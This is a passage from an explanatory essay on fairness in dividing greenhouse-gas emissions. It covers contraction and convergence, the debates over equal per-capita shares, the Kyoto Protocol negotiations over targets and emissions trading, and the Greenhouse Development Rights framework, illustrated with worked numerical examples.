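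Michael Meacher, Britain's environment minister, said in 1998 that contraction and convergence should be "one of the ideas on the table" in a future review of all countries' commitments. He credited it with "equity and logic" but warned of "huge political and practical issues". Campaigners counted his remarks as support, though they did not commit Britain to anything.

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent body that advised the British government, went much further in June 2000, in a passage reprinted in GCI's collection *Statements by Organisations*. The commission concluded that a lasting climate treaty would eventually have to give countries quotas on "a simple and equal per capita basis", and urged the government to press for contraction and convergence combined with trading. It calculated Britain's quota using 2050 as both the convergence date and the cut-off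 for population. At a limit of 550 parts per million, Britain would have to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by almost 60 per cent by 2050 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

These calculations had more effect on British targets than on British diplomacy. Adair Turner, who chaired the government's climate advisers, told a parliamentary committee in February 2009 that he could not imagine a fair and workable global deal without "roughly equal rights per capita to emit" by mid-century. A government can use equal shares to set its own target without asking other countries to accept them.

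The economist Ross Garnaut reviewed climate policy for the Australian prime minister and state premiers in 2008. In a later letter, reprinted in the Global Commons Institute's *Contraction & Convergence*, he wrote that contraction and convergence was "at the core of the proposals for international agreement" in his review. He combined equal entitlements with the "economic political reality" that adjustment would take time. But his role was advisory, and Australia continued to state its targets as percentage cuts from its own past emissions.

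The evidence for other supporters on the lists is weaker. GCI credited China with affirming a per-capita position through Song Jian, a state councillor, in October 1997. Song said that "many people, in particular the scientists" thought emission standards should be per capita, and in the same speech he said that China had no responsibility under the convention to reduce emissions. In 1998 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, demanded "equitable" allocations before any emissions trading, but its declaration did not mention population. GLOBE International counted the US Senate's 1997 resolution against a treaty without developing-country commitments as support because the resolution did not rule the scheme out.

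Poole's *High stakes in Nairobi* shows most clearly how far the idea was from being a negotiating position. He worked with GCI at the 2006 climate conference in Kenya, where he and his colleagues invited African delegations to discuss the scheme. More than 30 delegates came. All supported equity, but they could not agree on what it meant, and many wanted what Poole called "per capita plus", an equal share with an addition for rich countries' past emissions. GCI still could not get a common African position, even though the Africa Group had made its statement nine years earlier and Kenya's environment minister was publicly in favour.

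### The argument for equal shares and its critics

Contraction and convergence ends in equal shares per person, so anyone defending it as just has to show that equal shares are fair. The usual argument is that nobody owns the atmosphere's limited capacity to absorb emissions and no relevant difference between people gives some a larger claim to it, so each person is due an equal share and a country's share is the sum of its people's shares. The philosopher Peter Singer made a version of this argument in *One World* (2002). Critics have disputed each step of it.

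At a conference in Washington in 2001, Nancy Kete of the World Resources Institute, whose 1990 figures had provoked the Indian campaign, argued that nobody can own the atmosphere and that dividing it among all living people was therefore a category mistake. Paul Baer and Tom Athanasiou, supporters of equal shares, reported the exchange in EcoEquity's *The Pew Climate Equity Conference*. Kete had prepared her talk as a reply to Sunita Narain, but Narain was injured and could not come. Alex Evans of GCI stood in with ten minutes to prepare and kept saying that he was not making a moral argument.

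Baer and Athanasiou replied that every tradable permit is a form of property right, whatever its promoters call it. Kete's proposal gave countries targets for emissions per unit of economic output and let them sell permits if they beat those targets. It too divided the atmosphere, giving larger economies larger shares. Their argument applies to anyone who accepts a cap and trading. GCI had tried to avoid the problem by calling its allowances "quotas" instead of rights, since no state could appropriate a global commons.

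In 2011 Richard Starkey, a British climate policy researcher, examined the arguments for equal emission shares based on common ownership and concluded that they do not establish equal shares. People who own something in common can, for example, agree to use it according to need. The political philosopher Simon Caney makes a deeper objection. He argues that people want emissions only for what they provide, such as warmth, food and transport, and that someone with cheap hydropower can have all three with few emissions. He therefore sees no reason to equalise emissions separately from everything else that people have.

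Trading makes Caney's objection stronger, because it turns a share of the atmosphere into money. In the two-country example, A pays B $16 billion a year under equal shares, and it is reasonable to ask why the payment should depend on population instead of poverty. The American law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued in 2009 that there are better ways to help poor people than emission permits, since the most populous countries are not always the poorest.

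Defenders of equal shares see the payment as B charging A for using more than its share of something valuable, not as aid. Baer and Athanasiou argue that the real transfer of wealth already runs from poor countries to rich ones, because the rich use the common resource without paying. Caney's point still shows that equal shares cannot be all there is to climate justice. But a treaty that caps emissions has to divide them somehow, and it cannot wait until governments agree on how to distribute everything else.

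People in Canada need energy for heating that people in Kenya do not, and air conditioning creates a similar need in hot countries. The Royal Commission therefore suggested an extra allocation per person for countries with very low or high temperatures. Such adjustments would make little difference. If each person in A counted as 1.1 people, A's quota at convergence would rise from 160 million tonnes to about 173 million. Each person would have to count as six to justify the 480 million tonnes that A gets under grandfathering. The danger is that if climate adjustments were allowed, every country would ask for its own, causing the quarrel over criteria that Meyer wanted to avoid.

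Equal shares of future emissions do not account for who produced the past ones, which Baer and Athanasiou describe as a concession by developing countries. Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, suggested in 2009 that faster convergence could meet the demand for historical responsibility, but it can do so only in part. Even if A and B converged overnight, A would receive 4 billion tonnes over 25 years, whereas equal cumulative shares would leave it 14 billion tonnes in debt. To close that gap, A's emissions per person would have to fall well below B's, as the delegates in Nairobi who asked for "per capita plus" had understood.

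The rule would reward population growth, but too little for any government to raise its birth rate. An extra person would bring a very small country about 1.6 tonnes a year, worth $80. Country B would gain only about 0.3 tonnes, worth $16, because most of the new person's share would come out of the shares of other people in B. Harold Brookfield made a better objection in 1992, that growth in one country shrinks everyone else's quota. Singer proposed basing shares on projections of future population, so that a country would gain nothing by exceeding its projection. The Royal Commission proposed a cut-off date. Both would deal with the problem, but an early cut-off would take quotas from the countries whose populations were growing fastest, many of them in Africa.

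Equal per-capita shares are justified by the claims of individuals, but a treaty gives the quotas to governments. Posner and Sunstein point out that nothing obliges a government to pass the proceeds on to its poor. GCI said that contraction and convergence "applies within countries as well as between them" and that trade in quotas must not harm disadvantaged people, but its draft had no rule to ensure this. The same objection applies to any treaty that divides emissions among states, including one based on grandfathering, but it weakens the case for equal shares more because that case rests on individual claims. National quotas also let a rich household in Delhi use its poor neighbours' allowances, which is one reason some later proposals measured individual incomes.

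A slow transition to equal per-capita shares partly grandfathers rich countries' emissions. In *Distribution of a Global CO2 Budget*, Sargl, Wiegand and colleagues (2022) calculated national budgets for 2020 to 2100 under GCI's exponential formula, with convergence in 2050. They then looked for the weighting of population and current emissions that, applied once to the whole global budget, came closest to the same result. Population's weight was only 39 to 51 per cent, and it was lowest when the world delayed its cuts. The formula ends in equal shares, but the world has used up most of its budget by then.

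The Centre for Science and Environment's 1991 scheme had no transition period. GCI considered immediate equal shares "neither acceptable nor feasible" for industrialised countries, and the Royal Commission said they would force drastic cuts that would seriously damage those countries' economies. But both also proposed emissions trading, which removes the need for such cuts. With trading, a transition mainly protects industrialised countries from the cost of buying allowances.

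Some reformers thought the scheme was too generous to poor countries as well. Under GCI's formula, a very poor country soon receives more allowances than it can use. In 2006 Höhne and colleagues proposed a variant, which Sargl and colleagues describe. It lets countries emit freely while their emissions per person are below a threshold close to the world average, and applies the convergence formula only to countries above it. This removes the surplus allowances and the income from selling them. That income was GCI's main practical argument to African governments, and Poole had estimated it at $1.2 billion a year for Kenya, at only $10 a tonne.

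## Targets and emission rights in the Kyoto Protocol

Before negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, governments agreed that most countries would not get an emission quota, whereas contraction and convergence would have given one to every country. In Berlin in the spring of 1995, the first Conference of the Parties opened talks on emission targets for the Annex I countries and ruled out new commitments for developing countries. This decision, the Berlin Mandate, protected India and China from emission limits. It also meant that the talks would not settle how to divide emissions between rich and poor countries, a division India had asked for in 1991.

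Emissions per person could still affect how the rich countries divided emission cuts among themselves, and several of them wanted that. Then the United States asked for emissions trading, and governments had to consider whether a country with a target had a right to the emissions it sold. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000) follows both arguments from draft to draft. Depledge watched the negotiations and wrote the history under contract to the convention's secretariat, though the judgements are her own. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, reviewed it, so she may have treated him favourably.

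### Emissions per person as a criterion

At first most governments, including the United States, the European Union and the G-77 and China, wanted every Annex I country to make the same percentage cut. A smaller group wanted targets to differ between countries, but its members disagreed about what the differences should be based on.

| Proposed by | Basis for a country's target |
|---|---|
| France | Emissions per person, with average cuts of 7 to 10 per cent per person by 2010 |
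| Switzerland | Emissions per person |
| Norway and Iceland | Emissions per person, emissions per unit of GDP, GDP per person, share of renewable energy |
| Japan | The country's choice of a target based on emissions per person or one based on total emissions |
| Australia | Growth in population and in GDP per person, emissions per unit of GDP, emissions and fossil fuels in exports |
| Brazil | Contribution to the build-up of greenhouse gases in the air |

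France, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Japan emitted far less per person than the United States or Australia, so a per-capita criterion suited them. Norway and Iceland, which had plenty of hydropower, also wanted weaker targets for countries with a high share of renewable energy. Australia wanted weaker targets for countries with growing populations, because its own population was growing faster than that of most rich countries. Aubrey Meyer's complaint that every government could find a criterion to suit itself was a fair description of these talks.

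The proposals used emissions per person to adjust percentage cuts from what each country already emitted, so none of them was a per-capita entitlement. Suppose two rich countries each emit 100 million tonnes a year and must cut their joint emissions by 5 per cent. One has 5 million people (20 tonnes each) and the other has 10 million (10 tonnes each). If the percentage cuts are proportional to emissions per person, the first country cuts by 6.7 per cent and the second by 3.3 per cent, which leaves them at 18.7 and 9.7 tonnes a person. Equal per-capita shares would give everyone 12.7 tonnes, so the first country would have to cut by 37 per cent and the second could emit 27 per cent more.

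France came closest to the Indian idea, as it had in 1991. France and Spain proposed that the range of emissions per person and per unit of GDP should gradually narrow. The proposal appeared under "guiding objectives" in an early compilation, but the secretariat dropped that heading from the negotiating text of April 1997. France also withdrew its criterion for national targets once the European Union agreed on a common position of a 15 per cent cut by 2010 for every Annex I country.

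The European Union's members had divided that cut so unevenly that Luxembourg would reduce its emissions by 30 per cent while Portugal would increase its by 40 per cent. Australia promptly announced that targets under its own proposal would span the same range. The European Union replied that even its 15 members, already united in one organisation, had found it very difficult to agree on different targets, so a wider group had little chance of doing so. The argument was self-serving, but events in Kyoto supported it.

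### The Brazilian proposal

Brazil's proposal, submitted at the end of May 1997, was the only one to apply historical responsibility. Annex I countries would cut their emissions by 30 per cent by 2020 and divide the cut according to how much each had contributed to the rise in temperature. Because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, a country that industrialised early has a larger share of past warming than of current emissions. Suppose two rich countries each emit 500 million tonnes a year and must cut 100 million between them, but the first has caused three times as much warming as the second. A uniform target would require each to cut 50 million tonnes, whereas a division by contribution, in its simplest form, would require 75 million from the first and 25 million from the second.

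Countries that missed their targets would pay a penalty into a "clean development fund", which would finance climate projects in developing countries. The G-77 and China adopted the fund in October but not the formula, and asked for the same percentage cuts from every Annex I country. At Kyoto, the conference referred the formula to its scientific advisers for further study.

Brazil had designed its fund around a fine for emitting too much. In informal meetings in Tokyo in September 1997, and then behind closed doors in Kyoto, delegates turned the fund into the clean development mechanism, under which rich countries pay for projects in developing countries and count the resulting reductions towards their own targets. Rich countries would not accept the word "fund". The Protocol thus replaced the fine with a way of buying permission to emit more at home. According to the Earth Negotiations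 Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997), the United States took up the idea as a politically acceptable way to involve key developing countries.

### Estrada's list of numbers

Estrada gave the supporters of varied targets several chances to agree on a formula. He held consultations and a round table in March 1997. In August, the supporters of a uniform target merged their proposals into one text, but the supporters of varied targets could not, and their proposals went into the record one after another. Estrada told the officers of the talks that the only variation he could envisage was for each country to negotiate its own target. His October draft nevertheless included an annex listing every proposed criterion. Switzerland led two rounds of talks on the annex, the second in Kyoto, but neither changed the list.

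On 8 December, with three days of the conference left, Estrada told the Annex I countries to give him their numbers by three o'clock the next afternoon. None made a new official submission. He and the secretariat had already drafted a list based on earlier offers, what they had heard of the latest positions, and the strongest overall result they thought possible. The European Union got an 8 per cent cut, about halfway between the 15 per cent cut it had proposed and the American proposal of no change. That evening, Estrada issued a draft with a number beside each country's name and no annex of criteria.

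| | Estrada's number, 9 December | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | −8% | −8% |
| Switzerland | −8% | −8% |
| United States | −5% | −7% |
| Canada | −5% | −6% |
| Japan | −4.5% | −6% |
| Russia | −5% | 0 |
| New Zealand | 0 | 0 |
| Norway | +5% | +1% |
| Australia | +5% | +8% |
| Iceland | +10% | +10% |

By Depledge's count, all but nine of the 41 Annex I parties kept the number Estrada gave them. That count overstates his influence, because fifteen of the parties that kept their numbers were European Union members sharing a single figure, and the nine that changed theirs included the United States and Russia, two of the three largest emitters. At the final meeting, the column of targets was blank again. Delegates brought their figures to the podium, the secretariat typed them in, and the meeting adopted them with almost no discussion. The targets added up to a cut of 5.2 per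 cent.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin compared the negotiations over targets to a bargain-basement auction. A Russian delegate recalled answering one of Estrada's offers with "Not yet. Never." When the Americans learned that Japan had accepted a lower target than they expected, one of their lead negotiators rushed down the aisle to demand an explanation from Estrada.

Depledge calls this method of setting targets "a form of pledging", since each country adopted the target it could agree to. The targets became legally binding, unlike the self-chosen ones of the Paris Agreement, and each country had bargained over its own while watching the others. But no rule tied a country's target to any national characteristic. Switzerland, which had asked for targets based on emissions per person, had to cut by 8 per cent, while the United States, which emitted about three times as much per person, had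 to cut by 7 per cent.

The Protocol turned each percentage into a quantity of emissions for the years 2008 to 2012:

*assigned amount = target percentage × base-year emissions × 5 years*

If country A in the two-country example had base-year emissions of 600 million tonnes and the American target of 93 per cent of that base, it would be assigned 558 million tonnes a year, or 2,790 million over five years. Equal per-capita shares of a limit of 800 million tonnes a year would give it 160 million a year, or 800 million over the same period. Country B, as a developing country, would have no assigned amount.

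A larger base meant a larger assigned amount, so countries had reason to argue over it. In the last hours of the negotiations, Australia handed Estrada a sentence allowing countries whose land use was a net source of emissions in 1990 to add emissions from land-use change to their base. Estrada read it out and nobody objected. The provision increased the assigned amount of a country that had been clearing a lot of forest in 1990.

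### Why the budget became an "assigned amount"

The United States had proposed emissions "budgets" covering several years, partly to even out the effects of cold winters and recessions and partly because a fixed quantity of emissions is easier to trade. The G-77 and China disliked the word "budget" because it suggested an entitlement to emit, and they wanted the treaty to oblige rich countries to cut their emissions.

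In Kyoto, Luiz Gylvan Meira Filho of Brazil looked for a substitute term. Delegates rejected "emissions allocation" and other terms, and then "defined amount". The G-77 and China used the word "assigned" in their corrections to the draft, and on 8 December the United States suggested "assigned amount". The clauses on trading changed similarly. An October draft let countries transfer "emissions allowed". This became "part of an emission budget", because the first phrase might imply a right to emit, and finally "part of an assigned amount".

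Trading put a price on a high target, which would otherwise have been only a weak obligation, so a lot of money depended on the words used to describe it. With the American target, A would hold 558 million tonnes a year, worth $27.9 billion at $50 a tonne. Under equal shares, it would hold 160 million tonnes, worth $8 billion. If the larger amount was A's property, the treaty had rewarded A for its past emissions with an asset that B did not get. A later agreement that reduced A's share would also look like confiscation.

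In October 1997, the G-77 and China objected that emissions trading was too complex, implied the creation of "emission rights", lay outside the Berlin Mandate, and would turn an obligation to cut emissions into a commercial transaction. The European Union had a separate worry, which delegates called "hot air". Emissions in Russia and Ukraine had fallen steeply with their economies after 1990, so targets at the 1990 level would leave them with allowances to sell without any further effort. If country A's emissions fell to 400 million tonnes in a slump, it could sell allowances for 158 million tonnes a year for $7.9 billion, and the buyers could emit an extra 158 million tonnes.

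### Half past three in the morning

The final meeting began at about 1 a.m. on 11 December. The text on emissions trading had arrived just before midnight from talks among the rich countries, brokered by Canada. It was now a paragraph of Article 3, the article on targets, which was meant to show that targets came first. Countries that had been asking since October for the text to be deleted saw its placement there as a provocation.

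The meeting reached the paragraph at around 3.30 a.m., and about 50 speeches followed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that China proposed deleting it, with support from India and seven other countries. Mexico, Argentina, South Korea, Samoa and other developing countries wanted to keep it. Britain suggested a compromise under which no trading could begin until the Conference of the Parties had agreed on rules.

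India supported the British amendment and then proposed adding that the rules should provide "for equitable allocation of initial entitlements for such emissions trading". Seven countries backed this, and Zimbabwe also wanted a reference to a global ceiling on entitlements, based on contraction and convergence. China described equitable rules as a matter of human rights. If taken seriously, India's amendment would have reopened the whole negotiation, because nobody could trade on the basis of Estrada's numbers until governments agreed they were equitable. The United States objected strongly, saying the amendment would make the system unworkable, but added that the Indian and Zimbabwean proposals had elements that governments might want to consider in future.

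Estrada warned that the dispute could "blow up the whole protocol" and suspended the meeting. During the break, he took up a suggestion from the convention's executive secretary, Michael Zammit Cutajar, to move trading out of Article 3 into its own article. After the break, he read out the new text, now Article 17, and brought down his gavel. He read two of its sentences in the wrong order, so the promise of future rules still comes before the permission to trade.

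Under Article 17, the Conference of the Parties would define the "relevant principles, modalities, rules and guidelines" for emissions trading. Countries with targets in Annex B could trade to meet them, as a supplement to domestic cuts. India could argue that "principles" left room for equity, but the article did not mention equity, entitlements or population. Developing countries had no targets in Annex B, so they had nothing to trade under Article 17. Later that morning, India asked that the decision adopting the Protocol refer to "emission allowances", and Estrada gavelled the decision through without the reference.

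### How close contraction and convergence came

Campaigners for contraction and convergence remembered the night as a near victory. In GLOBE International's published account, China and India surprised everyone by saying they would accept emissions trading if governments allocated entitlements per person. The Africa Group then called for contraction and convergence, and the United States replied that this was not the moment. GLOBE International concluded that the equity argument was "finally being won".

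The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covered the conference independently, supports parts of this account, namely that Zimbabwe named contraction and convergence and that the United States left the idea for later. But the Bulletin reports that China and India tried to delete trading before India turned to entitlements, and the Indian wording it quotes refers to an "equitable" allocation without specifying equal shares per person. It attributes the reference to contraction and convergence to Zimbabwe alone, not to the Africa Group.

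Depledge mentions neither the Indian amendment nor the Zimbabwean one, and summarizes the whole debate as opposition to the text and requests for further study. Her history is the best evidence of how the wording changed and who drafted it, but its omission of contraction and convergence proves little, since it also omits nearly everything else said in those speeches. GLOBE International's account is reliable evidence of what the campaigners believed. Its claim that American officials privately called the scheme "the only game in town" comes from unnamed people at briefings, who reportedly added that China would have to accept the scheme first.

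China and India's resistance that week to limits on their own emissions is more telling, because contraction and convergence would have required such limits. On 5 December, New Zealand proposed talks on binding commitments for all but the least developed countries after 2014. The G-77 and China answered with one word, "no". On the last night, China and India also opposed an article that would have let developing countries take on targets voluntarily. Fourteen speakers opposed the article and 13 supported it, and Estrada deleted it for lack of consensus. The Bulletin's analysts thought the attack on trading had been partly a manoeuvre to exhaust the supporters of voluntary targets.

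The talk of entitlements seems to have been more than tactical. When Chen Chimutengwende of Zimbabwe, the outgoing president of the conference, opened the Kyoto meeting, he explained the order of events that many developing countries wanted. According to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its third session* (1998), he said that binding commitments for developing countries could not even be envisaged before agreement on "a fair system of apportionment of emission limits". The United States and its allies wanted developing countries to accept limits before any such system was settled. A per-capita treaty needed both an agreed system and limits on developing countries, but each side refused to take the step the other wanted.

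### The Senate's conditions

Even if the American delegation had accepted equal entitlements that night, it could not have committed the United States to them. The American constitution requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate before the president can ratify a treaty. In July 1997, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel, whose text GLOBE International reprinted. It opposed any agreement that set new limits for Annex I countries without "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

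The resolution was not legally binding, but it showed that a treaty following the Berlin Mandate had almost no chance of ratification. Its first condition could be met without contraction and convergence. At Kyoto, the American delegation suggested targets that would have met the condition while letting developing countries' emissions grow, without any reference to population. GLOBE International argued that the condition could only mean contraction and convergence, since the Senate wanted rich countries to reduce their emissions while developing countries limited theirs. The condition on economic harm was also a serious obstacle to equal shares, because the United States would have had to buy allowances on a very large scale.

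President Clinton never submitted the Protocol to the Senate. Estrada had prepared for an American refusal. The Protocol needed ratification by countries that had produced 55 per cent of Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, a threshold low enough that no single country could stop the Protocol from taking effect.

### No right to emit

Developing countries raised the issue of entitlements again while governments were working out the rules for emissions trading under Article 17. In 1998 the Non-Aligned Movement demanded that equitable emission entitlements for "all countries", in GLOBE International's wording, be set before any trading began. Such entitlements would have given India and China allowances to sell, whereas Article 17 limited trading to countries with Kyoto targets. But the declaration did not define "equitable", so it could attract support both from countries that wanted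 equal shares per person and from those that wanted past emissions or national income to count.

Governments agreed on the Protocol's rules in Marrakesh in November 2001, eight months after President George W. Bush had rejected it. The rules did not allocate entitlements to all countries. The UNFCCC's *Principles, nature and scope of the mechanisms*, the decision on trading and the other market mechanisms, recognised in its preamble that the Protocol "has not created or bestowed any right, title or entitlement to emissions". This answered the objection the G-77 and China had raised in 1997. Rich countries could not cite their Kyoto targets as proof that they owned a share of the atmosphere, and a later treaty could divide emissions differently.

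The denial that the Protocol created any right to emit was less useful to advocates of equal entitlements. If the Protocol gave nobody a right to emit, it did not support the claim that everyone had an equal one. Despite the denial, rich countries could sell parts of their assigned amounts, because the Marrakesh rules divided these into one-tonne units that governments could transfer to each other.

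The same preamble did call on Annex I countries to cut emissions at home in a way that would help narrow differences in per-capita emissions between developed and developing countries. France and Spain had proposed something similar before Kyoto. The provision concerned actual emissions, not entitlements, and set no common level, date or rate. Country A could satisfy it by cutting its emissions by 7 per cent, from 6 tonnes a person to 5.58, while country B stayed at 1 tonne.

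## Greenhouse Development Rights

Paul Baer and Tom Athanasiou defended equal emission shares against Nancy Kete in 2001 but gave them up within a few years. They had first tried to adapt equal shares to countries' different circumstances in a project called "Per Capita Plus", which failed. With Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict of the Stockholm Environment Institute, they then designed Greenhouse Development Rights, a framework that divides the cost of cutting emissions among countries rather than the right to emit.

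### Equal shares of too little

Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues explained the change in the second edition of *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* (November 2008). Their main reason was that the world had already used most of its carbon budget, so an equal share of what remained was too small to be fair. They calculated that for a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C, global emissions had to peak in 2013 and fall to 80 per cent below their 1990 level by 2050. Even if the Annex I countries cut their emissions by 90 per cent, developing countries' emissions would have to peak before 2020 and then fall by nearly 6 per cent a year, while most of their people were still poor.

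They also thought that contraction and convergence ignored the advantage rich countries had gained from past emissions, and that it treated fairly poor countries with high emissions, such as Russia, like rich ones. Like Simon Caney, they concluded that emissions matter only for what people get from them. They wanted a treaty to protect people's chance to escape poverty, and saw equal emission rights as a poor substitute.

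Rich countries had traditionally resisted equal shares, but Baer and colleagues believed that the real political obstacle had become developing countries with fairly high emissions, including China. This is consistent with the figures, since China's share of world emissions was then overtaking its share of world population.

### From income to obligation

The framework starts from an income below which nobody has to help pay for climate policy. The economist Lant Pritchett had estimated that people typically reach acceptable levels of schooling, health and nutrition at about $16 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries (purchasing power parity). Baer and colleagues added 25 per cent, a margin they admitted was somewhat arbitrary, and arrived at a "development threshold" of about $20 a day, or $7,500 a year. The first edition, *The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained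 World* (Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha, 2007), set the threshold at $9,000.

A country's capacity is the sum of each person's income above the $7,500 threshold. Someone who earns $10,000 adds $2,500, and someone who earns $5,000 adds nothing. The paper illustrates this with two imaginary countries, each with a million people and an average income of $5,000. In Fairland everyone earns the average, so the country has no capacity. In Unfairland 99 per cent of people earn $1,000 each and the other 1 per cent earn $401,000 each, so the country's capacity is about $3.9 billion.

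Responsibility is a country's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels since 1990, excluding those from consumption below the threshold. This exclusion applies Agarwal and Narain's distinction between luxury and survival emissions, which they did not use in their own calculations. Since few countries had data on emissions by income group, Baer and colleagues assumed that emissions are proportional to income within each country. If 40 per cent of a country's income is above the threshold, 40 per cent of its emissions count towards its responsibility.

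The two measures, each as a share of the world total, then go into a weighted average called the Responsibility and Capacity Indicator:

*indicator = a × share of world responsibility + b × share of world capacity, where a + b = 1*

The authors set both weights at 0.5 but accepted that other values were defensible. The table gives their results as percentages of the world total, based on the International Energy Agency's 2007 projections.

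| | Population, 2010 | Capacity, 2010 | Responsibility, 2010 | Indicator, 2010 | Indicator, 2020 | Indicator, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5 | 29.7 | 36.4 | 33.1 | 29.1 | 25.5 |
| European Union | 7.3 | 28.8 | 22.6 | 25.7 | 22.9 | 19.6 |
| China | 19.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
| India | 17.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

China's share nearly triples in twenty years because the projections show many more Chinese people crossing the threshold. The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, set targets only for the countries in Annex I, a list from the 1992 convention. Baer and colleagues thought nearly every other country had a short-term interest in staying off that list.

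A treaty could use the indicator to divide a bill. If climate policy cost 1 per cent of world output in 2020, the United States would owe $275 billion (1.5 per cent of its national income), the European Union $216 billion, China $98 billion and India $11 billion. Or it could use the indicator to set emission targets:

*emission allowance = baseline emissions − indicator × total cut the world must make*

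The baseline is what a country would emit without the treaty. Baer and colleagues took it from the same projections and subtracted the cuts that would pay for themselves. Rich countries would have to make all of those cuts at their own expense, and developing countries would have to make half of them at theirs.

### A and B again

In the two-country example, suppose everyone in A earns $40,000 a year. In B, 100 million people earn $15,000 and 300 million earn $3,000. Counting capacity alone, each person in A has $32,500 above the threshold, or $3,250 billion in total. The better-off people in B have $7,500 each, or $750 billion in total, and the rest of B has no capacity. A therefore has 81.25 per cent of the capacity.

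The two countries must cut 200 million tonnes in total. A must cut 162.5 million, from 600 million tonnes to 437.5 million, and B must cut 37.5 million, to 362.5 million. If A emits 480 million tonnes, it must buy allowances for 42.5 million from B. At $50 a tonne that costs $2.1 billion a year, compared with $16 billion under equal per-capita shares.

Country B owes something only because the method uses individual incomes. Its average income of $6,000 is below the threshold, so a calculation from national averages would have excused it entirely. *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* says the rich in poor countries should not be able to "hide behind the poor".

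Adding responsibility changes the result slightly. Suppose all the past emissions assumed earlier (24 billion tonnes for A and 6 billion for B) are recent enough to count. After the deduction for consumption below the threshold, A is responsible for 19.5 billion tonnes and B for 1.9 billion. If capacity and responsibility are weighted equally, A's share of the effort rises to 86 per cent, and A keeps 427.5 million tonnes.

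### Grandfathering in the baseline

Like the ability-to-pay rule, the framework divides up the cut in emissions, so A starts from the 600 million tonnes it already emits. No choice of threshold or weights can change that starting point. Even if A were responsible for the whole cut, it would keep 400 million tonnes, or 4 tonnes a person, while people in B had 1. Equal shares would give A only 160 million tonnes. One can fairly object that the method's baseline contains hidden grandfathering.

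Baer and colleagues rejected schemes that turn past emissions into rights, and they defend baselines on general grounds. They argue that negotiators always compare a proposed target with what their country would have emitted anyway, so it is better to publish the baselines and let other governments examine them. This answers the charge of concealment well, but a published baseline favours country A as much as a hidden one.

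A stronger reply is that they had in mind a far stricter limit than a cut of one fifth. The next table repeats the calculation, using capacity alone, for tighter limits (all figures in million tonnes a year).

| Global limit | A, Greenhouse Development Rights | A, equal shares | B, Greenhouse Development Rights | B, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 437.5 | 160 | 362.5 | 640 |
| 600 | 275 | 120 | 325 | 480 |
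| 400 | 112.5 | 80 | 287.5 | 320 |
| 200 | −50 | 40 | 250 | 160 |

At a limit of about 347 million tonnes, a cut of 65 per cent, the two rules give the same result. Greenhouse Development Rights gives A a larger allowance than equal shares would if the limit is looser, and a smaller one if it is tighter. A's allowance can even be negative, which could never happen under contraction and convergence.

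So a country like B should prefer the framework only if it expects the world to adopt a very strict limit. In 2008, India had good reason to doubt that this would happen. Its prime minister, Manmohan Singh, said in June of that year that every citizen of the planet must have an equal share of the atmosphere, even though the framework would have required almost nothing of India in the near term.

The baseline also gives every government a reason to exaggerate its future emissions. Suppose B persuades the others that it would have emitted 500 million tonnes instead of 400 million. The total cut grows by 100 million tonnes, of which B bears less than a fifth, so its allowance rises by 81 million tonnes, worth about $4 billion a year. A would gain only 19 million tonnes from the same exaggeration. The countries with the smallest obligations have the most to gain from a high forecast, and their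 future emissions are often the hardest to predict.

Baer and colleagues expected "plenty of gaming" over baselines, which are difficult to forecast even in good faith. They had to replace the scenarios in their first edition after a year because actual emissions were already above the highest one.

### More than a country emits

On the framework's strict path, rich countries' obligations soon exceed everything they emit. The European Union's allowance falls below zero in about 2022, and the American allowance by 2030. In 2020 the United States would have a baseline of 1,640 million tonnes of carbon (about 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide) and an obligation to cut 1,080 million. Even if it were on a path to cut its own emissions by 90 per cent by 2050, it would have to pay for about 500 million tonnes of cuts in other countries in 2020. China could meet its whole obligation of 380 million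 tonnes at home, and other countries would pay for another 350 million tonnes of cuts there.

*The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* intended this result, because developing countries had to cut emissions faster than they could afford to, so someone else had to pay. It also warned that rich countries might buy nearly all their cuts abroad and change little at home, and suggested that some restrictions on buying would be necessary.

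For American senators, the size of the payments was the greater problem. The framework gave obligations to China and India, which partly met the first condition of the Senate's 1997 resolution. But a bill of $275 billion a year, most of it probably to be spent abroad, would very likely have failed the condition on economic harm. Baer and colleagues pointed out that the United States already spent at least $500 billion a year on its armed forces. This shows that the country could afford the bill, but few senators had denied that. They objected to sending the money to economic competitors.

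### Data and individuals

The framework needs far more data than a census provides. It estimates each country's whole income distribution from the average income and the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality). The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework acknowledges that these estimates are less accurate for the very rich and the very poor. This matters a great deal in a poor country, where the few people at the top have nearly all the capacity.

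Revised price data can also move a country's share substantially. China's fell from 7.0 per cent in the first edition to 5.5 per cent in the second, although the lower threshold should have raised it. The fall was probably caused by World Bank figures, released just after the first edition, which showed that earlier estimates had greatly overstated the size of developing economies.

Some choices about how to count emissions favour one group of countries over another. Starting the count in 1990 helps countries that industrialised early, and so does counting emissions where goods are made rather than where they are used. In 2005, China's net exports of carbon in traded goods equalled 17.8 per cent of its domestic emissions. Leaving out emissions from forest clearing helps countries such as Brazil.

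In *A gentle critique of the Greenhouse Development Rights framework*, Shockley (2013) objects to deriving national obligations from individual ones. He argues that this misses important features of development and that some past emissions belong more to states than to individuals. Emissions from an army's fuel are an example, since no income group consumes that fuel. The framework spreads such emissions over the population by income and then exempts the part below the threshold.

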